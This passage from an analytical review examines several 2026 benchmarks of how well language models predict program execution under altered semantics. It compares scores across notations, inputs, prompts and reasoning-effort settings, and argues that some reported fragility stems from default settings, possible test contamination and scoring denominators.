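Thimmaiah and colleagues built PLSemanticsBench to test this, using a small language much like C, with integers, `if` and `while`. The model gets a program and a complete set of formal rules for the language, and must state the final value of every variable. An answer counts as correct only if every value is right.

A formal rule describes one step of execution, such as looking up a variable or leaving a loop whose condition is false. The researchers wrote the rules in two notations. The finer one has 78 rules and evaluates an addition in stages, first the left side, then the right side, then the sum. The coarser one has 36 rules and covers the addition in a single rule.

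The tests change the language's rules in two ways. In the swapped version, pairs of familiar operators trade meanings: `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or". If `a` is 10 and `b` is 3, then `a + b` gives 7, and a model that relies on the usual meaning of `+` will answer 13. In the other version, letters from the script of Caucasian Albanian, an extinct language, replace the operators and keywords, and only the rules explain what each one does. A model has not learned these symbols as code, so prior knowledge can neither mislead nor help it.

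Tests that redefine operators have some basis in real code. Python, C++ and Scala allow this, and some widely used libraries do it, though few make `+` subtract.

Before the main test, Thimmaiah and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to check whether the models could match rules in the notation to plain-English descriptions. Most models were nearly perfect, even with altered rules, so unfamiliar notation is unlikely to explain the failures on the main test.

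The table shows how often models got every variable right on 162 programs with a median length of 19 lines. The researchers adapted the programs by hand from coding problems. Models without reasoning training wrote out their working. DeepSeek trained the two "R1-distilled" models to imitate the reasoning of its large R1 model.

| Model | Access | Ordinary rules, coarse | Swapped, coarse | Swapped, fine | New symbols, coarse | New symbols, fine |
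|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 100% | 97% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | Proprietary | 99% | 79% | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| o3-mini | Proprietary | 100% | 41% | 63% | 84% | 95% |
| QwQ-32B | Open-weight | 98% | 71% | 7% | 82% | 86% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | Open-weight | 93% | 21% | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | Open-weight | 88% | 2% | 2% | 58% | 59% |
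| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Open-weight | 77% | 8% | 3% | 56% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 75% | 3% | 2% | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | Proprietary | 78% | 2% | 3% | 38% | 27% |

The abstract gives about 90% as the best score under ordinary rules, but the detailed results reach 100% on these short programs.

QwQ and o3-mini had both scored above 95% on Yang and colleagues' edited list functions, so the ability to trace an edited program doesn't carry over to an edited language. Reasoning training wasn't enough here either. The R1-distilled Llama, which reasons at length before answering, got 2% of the swapped programs right, no more than GPT-4o mini.

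Although proprietary models took the top three places in every column but one, this doesn't establish a general gap between proprietary and open-weight models, because no open-weight model in the test had more than 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 itself, with 671 billion, was not tested, although it had nearly matched o3-mini on the edited list functions. The ranking also depends on the notation. QwQ beat o3-mini by 30 points on swapped operators with the coarse rules and lost to it by 56 points with the fine ones. Scores rarely moved by more than 2 points between repeated runs, so sampling variation doesn't explain the reversal. Thimmaiah and colleagues offer no explanation, but the reversal suggests that a swap score partly measures how well a particular model handles a particular notation.

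Two larger sets of programs are harder. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B translated 165 contest solutions into the small language, with a median length of 106 lines. A random program generator, like those engineers use to find compiler bugs, produced another 165 with a median of 794 lines. The researchers tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and QwQ-32B on these programs. The results below are for the coarse rules.

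| Programs | Model | Ordinary rules | Swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 85% | 91% |
| Translated | GPT-5-mini | 96% | 76% | 86% |
| Translated | QwQ-32B | 83% | 31% | 61% |
| Random | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 26% | 49% |
| Random | GPT-5-mini | 51% | 14% | 23% |
| Random | QwQ-32B | 16% | 0% | 3% |

Gemini's near-immunity to swapped operators was therefore limited to short and moderately long programs. On the random ones it lost 43 points.

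### Does the program crash, and which rule does it break?

Some of the same researchers designed a task called PrEx to separate two possible reasons models fail these tests: they can't follow new rules, or the tests demand too many steps (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*). PrEx requires only a very short answer. The model gets the same kind of program and rules and must say whether the program runs to the end or stops with an error. If it stops with an error, the model must also name the rule that covers the error.

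One example program finds the whole-number square root of 10. It starts `i` at 1 and raises it until `i * i` exceeds `n`, counting the steps. In the broken version, the loop body sets `n` to 0 and then divides by `n`. This fails on the first pass, so a model can detect the error without tracing the rest of the loop.

Marinov and colleagues took 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five broken copies of each, each with a different error: a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, or the use of an undeclared variable. Of the resulting 2,946 programs, one in six is valid. Random guessing scores 16% to 18%.

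PrEx tests only open-weight models, so it gives no comparison with proprietary ones. It covers three families of small models: Mistral's Ministral 3 (3 to 14 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Coder (3 to 32 billion) and the R1-distilled Qwen models (14 and 32 billion). The table shows results under the coarse rules, with all the models writing out their working.

| Model | Short, ordinary | Short, swapped | Short, new symbols | Random, ordinary | Random, swapped | Random, new symbols |
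|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 99% | 77% | 98% | 89% | 58% | 68% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 99% | 79% | 91% | 88% | 54% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99% | 81% | 72% | 73% | 48% | 24% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 94% | 76% | 54% | 55% | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 69% | 49% | 32% | 47% | 31% | 22% |

Models did much better on the short programs when they wrote out their working. With new symbols, Ministral 3 14B scored 91% with written working and 32% without it. Newer models also had an advantage. Under ordinary rules, Ministral 3 3B scored 94%, while the older Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, which is the same size, scored 32%.

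On short programs, the best models handled the ordinary rules almost perfectly, and the R1-distilled Qwen handled new symbols just as well. All of these models lost about 20 points when the operators' meanings were swapped. A single type of error may account for most of that loss. When `*` means "divide", division by zero looks like `3045 * 0`, which is a harmless multiplication under the usual rules. The other four types of error look the same as before. Programs that divide by zero make up a sixth of the benchmark, so a model that missed all of them and nothing else would lose 16.7 points. Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on division by zero does fall under swapped operators, and that the strongest models' most common mistake on short programs was to declare a broken program valid.

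New symbols lowered scores most on the `break` and `continue` errors, which a model can recognise only by those keywords. In the paper's list of replacement symbols, both keywords become check marks, so models may have had trouble telling them apart. Across all the models, new symbols lowered scores on short programs by a median of 32 points, compared with 19 for swapped operators. In PLSemanticsBench, swapped operators lowered scores more. The kinds of errors in PrEx may explain the difference, since swapping operators affects only one of them.

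Some errors were clerical. In a five-line program that took a remainder after division by zero, the R1-distilled Qwen 32B correctly identified the problem but was marked wrong because it cited rule 24, which concerns something else, instead of rule 23. Citing the wrong rule became one of the most frequent failures on the random programs, so the low scores there partly reflect models mixing up entries in a long list of rules.

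### Old habits or too many steps?

Both papers conclude that models rely on what they learned in training instead of applying the rules they are given. The best evidence is the difference between swapped operators and new symbols on PLSemanticsBench. Both versions require a model to look up what each operator does, so they should be about equally hard if that were the main difficulty. With the fine rules, the R1-distilled Qwen 32B scored 77% with new symbols and 3% with swapped operators. The versions differ in that `+` already meant something to the model and the Caucasian Albanian letter didn't. Similarly, the familiar answer drew the models that reverted on edited list functions away from the right one.

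Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested whether new symbols lowered scores because rare letters can take up several tokens each, which lengthens the prompt. Replacing them with single-token symbols didn't improve GPT-4o mini's scores. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because they tested only one model, and its scores were already between 8% and 22%, with little room to fall.

Other results suggest the difficulty comes from the amount of work. Adding the ordinary rules to the prompt, which doesn't change the language, lowered Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's score on short programs from 50% to 29% when it had to answer directly. On full traces, where most models scored zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 32% right under ordinary rules and 35% with either alteration, so changed meanings can't explain its errors there.

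To remove the bookkeeping, the researchers also gave models a single statement and the current values of the variables, replaced the body of every loop with a stop instruction, and asked which rules apply and in what order. With the coarse rules, swapping the operators lowered QwQ's score by 7 points on this task, compared with 27 on whole programs. With the fine rules, it lowered the score by 5 points, compared with 91. These smaller losses seem to favour the number of steps as the explanation, but they may show only that matching symbols is easy. A model can often find the right rule by matching the symbol in the program with the symbol in the list, without calculating anything with the new meaning.

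Accuracy on individual variables shows more clearly what goes wrong. On the random programs with new symbols, Gemini got 85% of the variables right but only 49% of the programs entirely right, so its mistakes were few and scattered, which is consistent with it sometimes losing track. With swapped operators it got only 53% of the variables right. Either it misread operators much more often, or early misreadings spread to everything that depended on them. GPT-5-mini got only a third of the variables right with new symbols and about a fifth with swapped operators, so both changes nearly overwhelmed it.

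The number of steps alone doesn't explain the losses on long programs. The translated and random programs run for similar numbers of steps, with medians of 180 and 190, but under ordinary rules Gemini scored 94% on the translated programs and 69% on the random ones. The ninefold increase in steps from the short programs, which run for about 20, lowered Gemini's score by 6 points. The random programs' more tangled code, with many more lines, deeper nesting and far more variables that depend on one another, lowered it by another 25.

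Habit and workload may also combine. Under swapped operators, Gemini seems to keep applying the new meanings through long but orderly code, and to fall back on the old ones much more often when the code is hard to follow. A small, constant chance of lapsing each time a variable changes would not explain its scores. Gemini lost 3 points on the short programs, which change variables about 9 times in a typical run. At the same rate of lapses, its score on the random programs, with about 86 changes, would fall from 69% under ordinary rules to about 52%, but it scored 26%. On the translated programs, with about 62 changes, it would score 76%, but it scored 85%.

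## Is GPT-5.2 more fragile than small open-weight models?

GPT-5.2 is probably not more fragile than small open-weight models, although one study seems to show that it is. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) found that GPT-5.2's accuracy on CRUXEval fell from 99.1% to 79.6% when they gave the same functions new inputs. The accuracy of open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters changed by at most about 3 points, though they started with much lower scores. But GPT-5.2 scored between 76% and 80% in every other condition, so the 99.1% is the outlier. GPT-5.2 also appears to have answered without reasoning, because OpenAI turns reasoning off by default for this model and the researchers kept the default settings.

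### Ten new inputs for each function

Spiess and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts a function's output for one input can also predict its outputs for similar inputs. They mutated each original CRUXEval input in ways that suit its type, for example by changing one number in a list. They ran the functions on the new inputs to get the correct outputs, and put any input that made a function fail into a separate set. They kept only functions with ten different working inputs besides the original, which left 684 of the 800 functions and 7,524 questions per model.

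Two further tests kept the original input and changed the code. One rewrote the code without changing what it does, for example by swapping the two branches of a condition, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or adding dead code. The other replaced the names in each function with common names from 50 popular Python projects, which look natural but are unrelated to what the function does.

Eleven of the 14 models are open-weight, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, R1-distilled and NVIDIA Nemotron code-reasoning series. The largest has 14 billion parameters, so the study can't show how a large open-weight model would do. The three proprietary models are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 nano* describes as the fastest and cheapest version of GPT-5. Every model got CRUXEval's direct-answer prompt, which includes two solved examples and the instruction "Do NOT output any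 extra information".

The table shows nine of the 14 models.

| Model | Access | Original input | New inputs | Change (points) | All ten new inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Proprietary | 99.1% | 99.4% | +0.3 | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Proprietary | 96.8% | 96.6% | −0.2 | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Proprietary | 99.1% | 79.6% | −19.5 | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 14B | Open-weight | 67.3% | 65.1% | −2.2 | 33.5% |
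| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | Open-weight | 65.1% | 62.6% | −2.4 | 27.3% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | Open-weight | 64.9% | 62.9% | −2.0 | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | Open-weight | 47.2% | 47.8% | +0.6 | 21.1% |
| Nemotron 7B | Open-weight | 46.2% | 43.3% | −2.9 | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 36.4% | 33.8% | −2.6 | 11.8% |

### Program-level strict robustness

The last column is a measure that Spiess and colleagues introduce, program-level strict robustness (PSR). It is the share of programs for which a model gets the output right on every one of the new inputs:

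PSR = (1 / |*P*|) × Σₚ Πᵢ 1[*f*(*p*, *x*ₚᵢ) = *y*ₚᵢ]

Here *P* is the set of programs, *x*ₚᵢ is the *i*-th new input for program *p*, *y*ₚᵢ is the correct output and *f*(*p*, *x*ₚᵢ) is the model's prediction. The bracket equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The product of a program's ten results is 1 only if all ten predictions are right, and the sum counts those programs. A model that gets ten out of ten on one program and nine out of ten on another has an accuracy of 95% and a PSR of 50%.

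GPT-5.2 got all ten outputs right for 384 of the 684 programs. If its errors had fallen at random, an accuracy of 79.6% would have given a PSR of only about 10%. Instead, its errors were concentrated in the other 300 programs, where it got a little over half of the outputs right. One would expect this if some functions are too intricate for the model to work out without running them, though Spiess and colleagues didn't test that.

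The paper compares GPT-5.2's PSR of 56% with its 99% on the original inputs and concludes that the model is much less reliable than its benchmark score suggests. Part of the drop comes from how PSR is defined, as with CoRE's strict scores. But a model that was right 99.1% of the time on every input, with random errors, would still have a PSR of about 92%, so most of the drop comes from GPT-5.2's lower accuracy on the new inputs.

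### Small drops from low scores

GPT-5.2 lost far more accuracy on the new inputs than any open-weight model did, both in points and as a share of its original accuracy. It still scored 14.5 points higher on them than Nemotron 14B, the best open-weight model. It also led the best open-weight model by about 15 points on rewritten code and 10 points on renamed code. Someone choosing between these models for unfamiliar code would get more right answers from GPT-5.2.

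The open-weight models also lost more accuracy when the code changed than when the input did. Nemotron 14B fell from 68.6% to 57.9% on rewritten code. Nemotron 7B fell from 47.0% to 37.2%, a relative drop of 21%, close to GPT-5.2's 23%. Qwen2.5 14B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, lost 29% of its accuracy when the names changed, more than GPT-5.2's 24%. The claim that small open-weight models' accuracy barely changes therefore holds for new inputs but not for rewritten code or changed names.

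Spiess and colleagues write that an R1-distilled model with 14 billion parameters scored 76.75% on the original programs and held up well on altered ones, leaving a surprisingly narrow gap to GPT-5.2. That would narrow GPT-5.2's lead further, but their results tables don't include this model, and the abstract gives 67% as the top of the range for open-weight reasoning models. Readers can't check the comparison without the model's scores on altered code.

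### One high score out of six

Spiess and colleagues revised the prompt after finding that models did badly on inputs that raise errors. They added instructions to analyse the type and value of every variable and to name any error the code raises, and they replaced one of the two solved examples with a function that fails. They then reran the ordinary questions with this prompt. The table shows the accuracy of the three proprietary models in all conditions.

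| Prompt | Items | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 99.1% | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Original | New inputs | 79.6% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Original | Rewritten code | 76.4% | 87.9% | 95.8% |
| Original | Renamed variables | 75.8% | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| Revised | Original | 76.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% |
| Revised | New inputs | 76.0% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

With the revised prompt, GPT-5.2 scored practically the same on original and new inputs. The 19.5-point drop disappeared because GPT-5.2 did worse on the original inputs, making 163 errors instead of 6 on the same 684 questions. Scores on the new inputs changed by less than 4 points.

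Spiess and colleagues investigated why the revised prompt hurt GPT-5.2. With that prompt, the model wrongly predicted an error in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. These mistakes could explain nearly all of the drop on the new inputs, but only a small part of the 23-point drop on the original ones. They leave the rest unexplained.

If the drop measured how badly GPT-5.2 handles unfamiliar inputs, it should also have appeared under a different prompt. A simpler description of the six scores is that GPT-5.2, as the researchers ran it, gets 76% to 80% of CRUXEval-style questions right, and that something raised its score to 99% on one set of questions under one prompt. It is still unclear what raised it, and why GPT-5.2's usual score is so much lower than that of GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model.

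### What "default settings" meant

Spiess and colleagues used the default settings for all three proprietary models, because developers often don't adjust them. The defaults differ.

| Model | Default reasoning effort | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 79.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Medium | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | High | 99.4% |

GPT-5.2's reasoning effort defaults to "none", its lowest setting, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives medium as the default for GPT-5 Nano. Nano could not have run without reasoning, because models before GPT-5.1 don't support "none", according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives high as the default for Gemini 3 Pro. The models with higher default reasoning effort did better on the new inputs.

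OpenAI recommends GPT-5.2 with its default reasoning effort, "none", as a replacement for GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode. To replace the reasoning model o3, it recommends GPT-5.2 with medium or high effort. Spiess and colleagues thus compared something like a successor to GPT-4.1 with two reasoning models.

Several experiments suggest that the effort setting can produce gaps this large or larger. In the October 2026 benchmark of long program runs, GPT-5.6 Sol got half as many short runs right with minimal effort as with high effort. Evidence from tasks other than code is similar.

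- Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.4 shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether one person was in front of another. It scored 77.1% with no reasoning, 97.7% with low effort and 99.4% with medium effort. Guessing would score 50%.
- *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) covers words such as "here" and "this", whose meaning depends on the context. GPT-5.2's accuracy, averaged over the types of item, was 0.156 with no reasoning and 0.942 at the highest effort. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, scored at least 0.307 at every setting, so it too beat GPT-5.2 without reasoning.
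- On the 300 logic puzzles of *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many at the highest effort as with no reasoning, even though 35% of the requests at the highest effort failed before the model replied.

Turning reasoning off can also reduce accuracy only slightly. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, tested five pairs of models on 500 problems from older benchmarks and real Python projects. The version with more reasoning was only about 5 points better on average at predicting inputs and outputs. One pair consisted of differently trained versions of Code World Model, so that average doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. When reasoning was turned off in the same model, output prediction scores fell by only 2.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.2 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

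The prompts probably explain the contrast. Liu and colleagues asked the models to work through the program step by step, so a model with reasoning switched off could still write its working in the answer. Spiess and colleagues asked for only the answer, so GPT-5.2, with no hidden reasoning, had nowhere to keep track of the variables. OpenAI's guide instead advises developers using GPT-5.2 at its default setting to ask the model to outline its steps before it answers.

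A score of 76% to 80% is unsurprising for a strong model under those conditions, and it is higher than GPT-4 and Code World Model scored on CRUXEval with direct prompting. Different default settings could explain why Nano beat GPT-5.2, even if Nano isn't the better model. This is an inference, because nobody has published results from the same test with GPT-5.2 at medium effort, and the companies' pages don't show which settings the researchers' requests used.

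Another of the study's results is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions in each run, such as checking a condition or starting another pass of a loop. Averaged over the 14 models, accuracy was 58.5% on runs with at most one decision and 33.7% on runs with more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro, which has the highest default effort, was the only model that didn't do worse as the number of decisions increased. But it made only about 50 errors in total, too few to say much about how they vary with the number of decisions.

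### The quantization hypothesis

Spiess and colleagues explain Nano's lead differently. They suggest that Nano is a quantized version of GPT-5, with weights stored at lower numerical precision to make it cheaper to run. It might also be distilled from GPT-5. Some earlier research found that quantization acts as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Such a model should rely less on the exact form of a question it has seen before.

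The hypothesis is possible but has little support. OpenAI's descriptions of Nano mention its speed, price and size, but not how the company made it. Less overfitting would explain a smaller drop from familiar to new items, but with the revised prompt, GPT-5.2 scored the same on original and new inputs, and Nano was still 21 points ahead on both. Nano also wasn't especially stable when the code changed, losing more than 9 points on the rewritten programs.

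GPT-5 outperforms the smaller Nano on other coding tasks when both run at the same effort. At high effort, OpenAI reported scores of 74.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Nano on SWE-bench Verified, and 88.0% and 48.4% on Aider polyglot, a code-editing test. These tests involve writing and repairing code, so they don't directly measure output prediction, but the results make it unlikely that a small model would beat OpenAI's later flagship by 17 points under the same settings. Running GPT-5.2 at medium effort would be an inexpensive way to choose between the two explanations.

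### Where could the 99% come from?

The default setting explains why GPT-5.2 might score under 80%, but it makes the model's 99.1% score harder to explain. A model that answers immediately shouldn't get 678 of 684 questions right if it gets only four in five nearly identical ones right. The new inputs aren't harder in general, since Nano and Gemini scored the same on both kinds of input. The explanations below are inferences from the published scores.

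GPT-5.2 may have memorised the test items. OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-5.2*, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as August 2025, and CRUXEval's questions and answers have been public since 2024. Memorisation could raise its score on the original items without helping on new inputs or renamed code. Gemini's stability is consistent with this, because a model that works out the answer doesn't need to remember it. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also found that GPT-5.2 scored near-perfectly on original items but much lower on some rewritten ones, and they warn that training on the test items may have inflated the original scores.

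But memorisation would have had to be almost complete. At its accuracy on the new inputs, GPT-5.2 should have missed about 139 of the original questions, but it missed 6. The result with the revised prompt is also hard to explain by memorisation. That prompt contained the same functions and inputs, so if these had triggered memorised answers, most of the benefit should have survived. Yet all of it disappeared. Memorisation can explain this only if the model had learned the items together with the benchmark's own instructions and examples, which are also public.

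Sensitivity to the prompt can't explain the drop by itself. The researchers used the same prompt for the original items, the new inputs, the rewritten code and the renamed code, and GPT-5.2's score still fell by 20 to 23 points. Changing the prompt lowered its score by less than 4 points on the new inputs, where memory can't help, so the prompt has a large effect only in combination with something else about the original items.

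The remaining possibility is that the researchers obtained the original-item score under other settings, for example in an earlier run with reasoning on. This would explain all six scores, since GPT-5.2 would have scored 99% with reasoning, like Gemini, and 76% to 80% in the five conditions without it. The paper has one small hint that the baseline was a separate run. In the comparison with altered code, GPT-5.2's score of 75.75% on renamed programs is exactly 606 out of 800, but no whole number out of 800 gives its baseline of 99.24%, so the two scores must have been calculated from different numbers of graded replies.

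That hint is weak, because the baselines of Nano and Gemini don't fit 800 items either, and a few failed requests would have the same effect. A change of settings would also contradict the paper, which describes default settings for all three models, and would not explain why Orvalho and Kwiatkowska saw a similar pattern. A baseline run with reasoning on is the explanation that best fits the published numbers, followed by memorised items. The number of reasoning tokens in each reply would show whether the settings differed.

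Whichever is right, the 99% is poor evidence that GPT-5.2 can predict outputs almost perfectly at its default setting, and the drop from 99% is poor evidence that it is more fragile than a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Predicting errors

The prompt's effect is clearest on inputs that make a function fail. Python then raises an exception, an error with a type and usually a message. For example, asking for the fifth element of a three-element list raises an `IndexError` with the message "list index out of range". Predicting exceptions is useful in debugging, but the original CRUXEval doesn't test this.

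The set contains 834 such inputs. Under the strict measure, a reply counts as correct if it contains the right exception type or message, or one of a few other accepted phrases, such as "infinite" for a loop that never ends. The table shows the results with four prompts.

| Prompt | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.8% | 72.0% | 48.6% |
| Plus the instruction on types | 15.6% | 73.5% | 81.9% |
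| Plus the instruction and example on exceptions | 80.6% | 88.5% | 98.2% |
| Plus both | 81.3% | 89.9% | 98.9% |

Once the prompt mentioned exceptions, GPT-5.2's score rose by 66 points to 80.6%, close to its level on ordinary questions, so the model could evidently recognise most of the errors. The original prompt asks for a literal value and doesn't say what to do if there isn't one, so a model that follows it closely will invent a plausible output. Spiess and colleagues suspect that this caused the low scores.

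GPT-5.2 improved on this set, but it also began to predict errors for some functions that work. Every function in the set fails, so a model can raise its score just by predicting errors more often. A fairer test would mix failing and working inputs without telling the model which to expect, and score both together.

Even the 14.8% is probably too high. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 did badly on nearly every common type of error, getting 5% of `TypeError` cases and 25% of `IndexError` cases right, but it got 83% of `KeyError` cases right. Python raises a `KeyError` when a program looks up a dictionary entry that doesn't exist, and the message is just the missing key. A reply that repeats the function's input could contain that key and count as correct. `KeyError` cases make up 45 of GPT-5.2's 123 correct answers, and excluding these cases, its score would be 10%.

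Spiess and colleagues ran the exception test only on the three proprietary models, so it gives no evidence on whether open-weight models are better or worse at predicting errors, or whether they would improve as much with a clearer prompt.

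## Why do the most accurate models show the largest drops?

When Orvalho and Kwiatkowska rewrote test programs without changing what the programs do, the two most accurate models in their study lost the most points. Unrolling loops in the LiveCodeBench programs lowered GPT-5.2's score from 97.1% to 29.0% and CodeGemma's from 33.2% to 10.9%. The main cause is probably that many programs have no loop to unroll, and the scoring seems to have counted each of them as a failure for every model. All the models would then keep about the same fraction of their scores, and those that started highest would lose the most points. This doesn't fully explain Gemini 3's results.

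### Five attempts and an expert's verdict

The study covers two proprietary models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and seven open-weight ones: CodeGemma, Mistral, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen3-Coder, IBM's GraniteCode, and SemCoder, a research model trained to describe a program's execution in words. Each model got a function and an input and had to state the output and explain its reasoning. If the answer was wrong, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska said so and asked again, up to five times. SemCoder and Mistral can't handle a follow-up message, so they had one attempt.

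The scores therefore include answers that were correct only after feedback, unlike pass@1. These made up about 9% of GPT-5.2's correct answers on LiveCodeBench, so its first-attempt accuracy was near 89%. Feedback also reveals the answer when only two answers are possible. For example, one function checks whether a string is an acronym of a list of words. For the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", the right output is `False`, because the first letters spell "aa". GraniteCode answered `True`, was told this was wrong, and switched to `False`.

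Experts then graded the explanations behind the correct LiveCodeBench answers as sound reasoning at the first attempt, sound reasoning after feedback, or correct guesses based on flawed reasoning. The last column below combines accuracy with these grades.

| Model | Correct answers | Share of these with flawed reasoning | Correct with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% |
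| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 0.2% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 63% | 10.3% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51% | 3.0% | 49% |
| SemCoder | 48% | 16.1% | 40% |
| GraniteCode | 35% | 43.1% | 20% |
| CodeGemma | 33% | 44.7% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 | 39% | 55.1% | 17% |
| Mistral | 33% | 50.0% | 16% |

By this measure, the proprietary models lead by more than they do on accuracy alone. CodeGemma correctly answered `False` to the acronym question but gave a flawed explanation. It said that the first letter of each word is "a" and the first letter of the string is also "a", which, if anything, supports `True`.

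The grades are less exact than their decimal places make them look. GraniteCode explained its corrected answer by claiming that the first letters of "an" and "apple" are "an", yet Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present this as an example of sound reasoning. Another of their examples asks how many whole numbers lie in the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8. Llama 3.2 corrected its answer from 8 to 7, but its explanation listed only six numbers because it left out the 3. If the experts were often this lenient, the reported shares of flawed reasoning for the small models are too low.

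It also matters whether a model explains itself before or after it answers. In the published exchanges, GPT-5.2, CodeGemma, GraniteCode, Llama 3.2 and Mistral answered first and explained afterwards, so the written explanation can't have produced the answer. SemCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder worked through the program first, and they had far fewer flawed explanations than the other small models. This order may account for part of the difference between the small models, but one or two exchanges per model are weak evidence.

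### The drop under loop unrolling

Loop unrolling, which moves a loop's last iterations to after the loop, produced the largest drops in the study. The table shows eight of the nine models on LiveCodeBench. Its figures come from *From Brittle LLM Code Reasoning to MaxSAT-Based Verified Repairs* (Orvalho, 2026), a talk that presents the same experiments.

| Model | Original | Unrolled | Drop (points) | Share of score kept | 70% of the original score |
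|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 29.6% | 70.4 | 30% | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 29.0% | 68.1 | 30% | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5% | 15.4% | 35.1 | 31% | 35.4 |
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 15.2% | 32.8 | 32% | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6% | 9.4% | 29.2 | 24% | 27.0 |
| GraniteCode | 34.9% | 8.4% | 26.5 | 24% | 24.4 |
| CodeGemma | 33.2% | 10.9% | 22.3 | 33% | 23.2 |
| Mistral | 32.6% | 10.4% | 22.1 | 32% | 22.8 |

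Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that the top proprietary models are among the most fragile, with drops of up to 70%, and that high accuracy on the original programs doesn't imply robustness. They argue that larger models and more training code won't solve this, because the models have no built-in formal rules for what programs mean. Spiess and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.2 from their own tests.

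But all nine models keep a similar share of their score, between 24% and 33%, although the best model was right every time at the start and the worst only a third of the time. It would be a strange coincidence if models from seven or eight developers were all equally bad at reading an unrolled loop.

The pattern is easy to produce without any fragility. Suppose a rewrite can be applied to a share *c* of the programs, and every other program counts as a failure. Suppose also that the rewrite doesn't affect the models at all. A model with original accuracy *a* then scores

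*b* = *c* × *a*

and its absolute drop is

*a* − *b* = (1 − *c*) × *a*

The drop is proportional to *a*. If *c* is 30%, every model loses 70% of its original score, and the last column of the table shows this predicted drop. The actual drops, which range from 22 to 70 points, differ from the predictions by at most 2.2 points.

Many programs lack the structures that some rewrites change. The acronym function, for example, is a single line that compares the string with the joined first letters. Its comparison can be mirrored, but it has no loop statement to convert or unroll and no if-else to swap.

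### Evidence for the arithmetic

This explanation is an inference. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska don't report how many programs each rewrite changed, and the code and data don't appear to be public. Orvalho's *Publications* links to code for most of his other papers but doesn't list this one. The published figures still allow two checks.

The scores on rewritten programs in Orvalho's talk almost certainly use all 479 LiveCodeBench programs as the denominator, even for rewrites that can't apply to every program. All 40 scores match a whole number of programs out of 479. GPT-5.2's 29.0%, for example, is 139 programs. Only about half of all percentages with one decimal place would match a whole number of programs by chance.

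An earlier version of the paper, which covered six open-weight models, provides a stronger check. In both versions, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report how many programs each model got right only after a rewrite. SemCoder's twelve figures are identical to the decimal in the two versions, so they almost certainly come from the same set of answers. Yet its reported accuracy on the rewritten programs differs greatly between the versions.

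| Rewrite | LiveCodeBench, earlier version | LiveCodeBench, latest version | CRUXEval, earlier version | CRUXEval, latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 48.0% | 51% | 50.6% |
| `for` to `while` | 44% | 40.1% | 51% | 25.2% |
| Mirrored comparison | 48% | 48.9% | 51% | 29.9% |
| Renamed variable | 49% | 62.4% | 50% | 55.8% |
| Swapped if-else | 42% | 40.3% | 46% | 30.4% |
| Unrolled loop | 48% | 15.2% | 47% | 12.8% |

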